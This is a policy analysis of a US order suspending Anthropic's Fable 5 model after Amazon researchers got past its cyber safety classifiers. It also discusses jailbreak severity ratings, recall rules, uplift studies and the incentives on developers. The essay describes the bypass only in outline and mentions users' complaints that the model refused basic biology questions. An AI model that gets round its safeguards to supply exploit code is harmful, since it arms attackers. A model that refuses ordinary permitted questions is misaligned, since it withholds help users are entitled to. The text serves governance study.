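Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials gave reporters other reasons. One told Axios that competing models didn't pose the same threat because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised it.

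Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had already asked Commerce to explain its technical evaluation, but the government doesn't appear to have published one. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

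This was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something. Kessler said such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

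Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allowed this. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but restricted every foreign national. It's also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question, since the user never receives the model's parameters or code. The government could argue that foreign companies can copy a model by training their own on its answers. But the export rules don't control ordinary compiled software for that reason, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its original code.

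Export controls are a poor basis for a recall scheme, even if the courts accept this use of them. They govern who receives a technology, whereas the EU's recall powers concern a model's risks and its provider's legal duties. Anthropic also says the letter gave no details of the security concern, which left the company without a clear standard to meet.

### Whether the bypass gave attackers anything new

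Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique gave attackers no uplift. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor, already known and easy to find with other public models. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

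Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

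Anthropic's comparison shows that people could have got Amazon's results elsewhere, but it doesn't show how far the same technique could have gone with harder software. That matters because the technique might also have produced results that people couldn't get elsewhere.

Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos. Testers could check this by comparing Fable 5, with the bypass, to the best other models on sale on 100 unfamiliar programs containing flaws of varying difficulty. Neither side appears to have published such a test. The government therefore had good reason to investigate quickly, but the public evidence doesn't justify taking the model away from everyone.

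The exploit code may still have broken Anthropic's rules. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of uses that includes writing exploits among those its classifiers should block, although Anthropic describes the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work. Even if the code broke the rules, the classifiers had failed to block something that everyone already knew the model could do.

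### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
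| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The assessor adds the scores to get a level from 0 to 4: none, low, medium, high or critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with others.

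Mitchell (2026) reports two of Anthropic's example jailbreak ratings in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Anthropic gives a 4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and a 0 to a harmless database attack of the sort found in common tutorials.

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain rates 0, however broad or easy to use it is. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have scored for capability gain in December 2021 therefore rates 0 today, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

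Amazon's technique would presumably also rate 0 if Anthropic's comparison is right. But if an assessor gave it even one point for capability gain, the other three scores would count too, and some might be high, since Amazon found the technique within days of the model's release. The rating therefore depends heavily on one judgement about what other tools can do. Somebody independent should make that judgement, because a developer has an interest in finding that other tools can do the same, and the rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent a low initial score.

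With small changes, the scale could also grade cases where a model exceeds its declared capabilities. Capability gain and breadth could stay as they are. Ease of weaponization could measure how much work it takes to build the scaffold that brings out the ability, and discoverability could measure whether that scaffold is public.

### A strict rule and a risk-based rule

A strict rule would require recalling any model proven to exceed its declared capabilities, while a risk-based rule would require recall only if the extra capabilities added serious risk beyond that already posed by other available tools.

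A strict rule about capabilities wouldn't have affected Fable 5, because Anthropic had repeatedly warned that models of this class were exceptionally good at hacking. But a strict rule about safeguards could have led to its recall over a single piece of exploit code, and could lead to the recall of the repaired version too. If the new classifier stopped exactly 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting past it at least once.

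Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but Herrera and Nolan report that many experts also consider every current model vulnerable to some kind of jailbreak. The Cato Institute argued that if the government thinks such restrictions are legal and necessary, it should apply them to many other developers' models. A strict rule for safeguards could work only if developers declared a failure rate instead of promising to block everything.

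Under a risk-based rule, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale while Anthropic improved the classifier, provided other models really could do the same things. If the bypass had given the public hacking abilities that only Mythos had, the government could have justified a suspension until Anthropic fixed the problem.

The rules also give different results for the sample declaration, which limits a model to fewer than 5% of a family of expert security tasks. Suppose an outside group runs 100 new tasks on the model and on the best other model available. The last row shows a developer that declared a much higher limit:

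| Declared limit | Model's successes | Best other model's successes | Strict rule | Risk-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 15 | Recall | Correct the declaration |
| 5% | 12 | 2 | Recall | Recall if the extra successes could cause serious harm |
| 50% | 40 | 2 | No action | No action |

In the last case, the model is far more dangerous than anything else on sale, but neither rule applies because the developer declared its dangerous capabilities. A government would need a separate limit on what anyone may release.

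The strict rule has the advantage that nobody has to estimate harm. Testers count successes, and the developer can't delay a decision by arguing about its competitors. If a model exceeds one declaration, its other declarations may also be wrong. If a developer's testers underestimated its model's hacking ability by more than half, they may have made the same mistakes when testing its knowledge of biology. It could be prudent to stop supplying the model until somebody finds out what went wrong.

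But a strict rule can hurt customers without protecting anyone. In the first case in the table, an attacker could switch to the better model the same day, while honest customers would lose a product they relied on. According to Nolan, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Recalling a security model can also leave defenders with worse tools for finding flaws in their own systems.

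For a single exceedance, the risk-based rule is better if a regulator can make the comparison reasonably quickly. The strict rule is more attractive for abilities so dangerous that a few days' delay could be disastrous.

### How a moving baseline lets risk rise

A regulator that compares each new model only with those already on sale may never find a reason to act, even as the total risk grows. Suppose the regulator recalls a model if it raises attackers' chance of success by more than 50% compared with the best existing model, and each new model raises it by 20%. After ten releases, attackers are about six times as likely to succeed as they were at the start, but no model has qualified for recall.

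One careless developer could also weaken the rule for everyone by publishing an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, because later models with that ability would then add nothing to what was already available. Two companies that released similar models in the same week could each cite the other's model in their defense.

A fixed baseline, such as the tools available on 1 January 2026, would show the whole increase. But sooner or later every new model exceeds it, and recalling one of them achieves little while the others stay on sale. Regulators could use the current baseline to decide whether to recall a particular model, and the fixed one to determine when they had to deal with the whole industry. If they set the industry-wide limit at three times the original risk, the industry in the example would cross it at the seventh release. The government could then require every developer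 to restrict the ability, or it could pay to repair the software that attackers were most likely to target.

### Why a high test score may not mean much uplift

Comparing test scores is quicker than measuring what people can do with a model, but the two can give different results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the performance of people using AI divided by the performance of people using only conventional tools. A ratio of 1 means the AI doesn't help, and 5 means people do five times as well. If they can't do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the researchers treat as a reason for the highest level of scrutiny.

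*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without the models' safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

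The best models already beat experts on written biology tests. In a laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, but the interval excludes the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a dangerous effect.

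The models did seem to help people get started. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. When the researchers later combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

Novices didn't always know what to ask, and the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Written tests also don't measure whether someone can keep cells alive. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

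The models in this trial are well over a year old, so its results are weak evidence of how dangerous today's models are. But the trial shows how a strict rule based on test scores could go wrong. If one of those models had exceeded a declared limit on a written biology test, the rule would have required its recall, even though the model made no significant difference to whether novices completed the work. Scores are probably a better guide to uplift in hacking, because the model can carry out the attack itself, as GPT-6 Astra did when it broke into a simulated company network.

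The eight weeks of laboratory work also took more than twice as long as the whole dispute over Fable 5. A regulator would usually have to act on test scores first and measure uplift later. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict uplift from a new model's scores, and running new trials as spot checks and when a prediction is worrying. That could work eventually, but they found that existing studies of harmful uplift are few, often too small and hard to compare.

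### What each rule rewards

Under a strict rule, a developer's safest declaration is one its model can't exceed. If tests suggest a success rate of 1%, the developer could declare a limit of 50%, or go back to calling the model's hacking ability "limited". Careful testing before release would then be mostly a waste of money, since the model would probably stay below 50% anyway. After release, the developer would have a reason not to repeat its tests, because the results might be grounds for recalling its own product.

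Competitors would have the opposite incentive. A rival could spend $20,000 on computing to run 100 tasks and perhaps get a product worth billions recalled. This scrutiny might be useful, but rivals would have no reason to mention that their own models did just as well.

The Fable 5 order may make companies more cooperative before a release but less willing to volunteer bad news afterwards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being transparent with the government (Nolan). Anthropic had told officials about the release several times beforehand and had worked with them on testing the safeguards, but that didn't prevent the order. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models. Anthropic has since promised officials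 earlier access to models, staff to help them test and computing power for research.

A risk-based rule gives developers a reason to make rivals' models look strong. A developer could spend two weeks getting a rival's model to complete a task and only an afternoon trying the same task with its own. The rule also treats the first company to reach a dangerous ability more harshly than one that reaches it six months later. And if a wrong but harmless declaration carries no penalty, developers have little reason to declare accurately.

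### Making accurate declarations worthwhile

One remedy is to require more burdensome safeguards for models with higher declared limits. A developer could still declare 50%, but it might then have to limit access to approved customers. *Certified Safe* relies on a similar incentive for the estimates developers would submit before training.

Suppose a recall would cost a developer $100 million. If it declares a limit of 20% instead of 5%, it has to spend $30 million on extra safeguards and faces only a 1% chance of a recall. Its expected costs might look like this:

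| True success rate | Chance of a recall if it declares 5% | Expected cost of declaring 5% | Expected cost of declaring 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | $20 million | $31 million |
| 12% | 80% | $80 million | $31 million |
| 12% | 20% | $20 million | $31 million |

In the first two cases, an accurate declaration also costs the developer less. In the third, outsiders are unlikely to catch the developer, so it saves $11 million by declaring a limit it knows is too low. With these figures, the remedy works only if a false declaration leads to a recall more than 31% of the time. A heavier penalty would lower that percentage, but it would also give developers more reason to hide what they found.

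Strong safeguards take enough work to influence a developer's choice. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Safeguards can also annoy customers. After the model's return, some users complained that it wouldn't answer basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

More expensive safeguards won't discourage vague declarations, because nobody can tell which level a "limited" ability belongs to, so the regulator would have to reject any declaration that testers couldn't check.

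A second remedy is to have outsiders write the tests. This would stop a developer from choosing tasks that its model is bad at, or from giving a rival's model more help than its own. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes review the plans for uplift studies and register them confidentially before researchers collect data. An institute could do the same for declarations by fixing the tasks, the scaffolds, the comparison models and the result that would count as exceeding the declaration. It would need access to the developer's software, and would have to keep replacing tasks as they leaked.

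Outside testing alone wouldn't have prevented the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had also warned that narrower jailbreaks were likely, but it had no agreement with the government about what would happen when somebody found one.

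Under such an agreement, a proven exceedance could trigger an investigation instead of a recall. The developer might have ten working days to show, using tests approved by an outside institute, that the exceedance added no serious risk. Meanwhile, it would have to limit the ability in question. If it couldn't show this in time, the limits would stay and the regulator could order a recall. A developer that promptly reported its own exceedance would face no penalty for the mistake, but would still have to correct the declaration and accept any limits needed for safety.

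This would keep the strict rule's clear trigger while avoiding recalls that protect nobody. It would also give the developer a reason to gather evidence quickly, because uncertainty would count against the developer. In the case of Fable 5, Anthropic could have had Opus 4.8 handle all requests to find vulnerabilities while an institute tested Amazon's technique on harder software. Security teams would have lost some help for a couple of weeks, but people using Fable 5 for other work would have kept access to it.

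The regulator would still need the power to shut a model down immediately, because ten working days would be far too long if attackers were already using one against a power grid.
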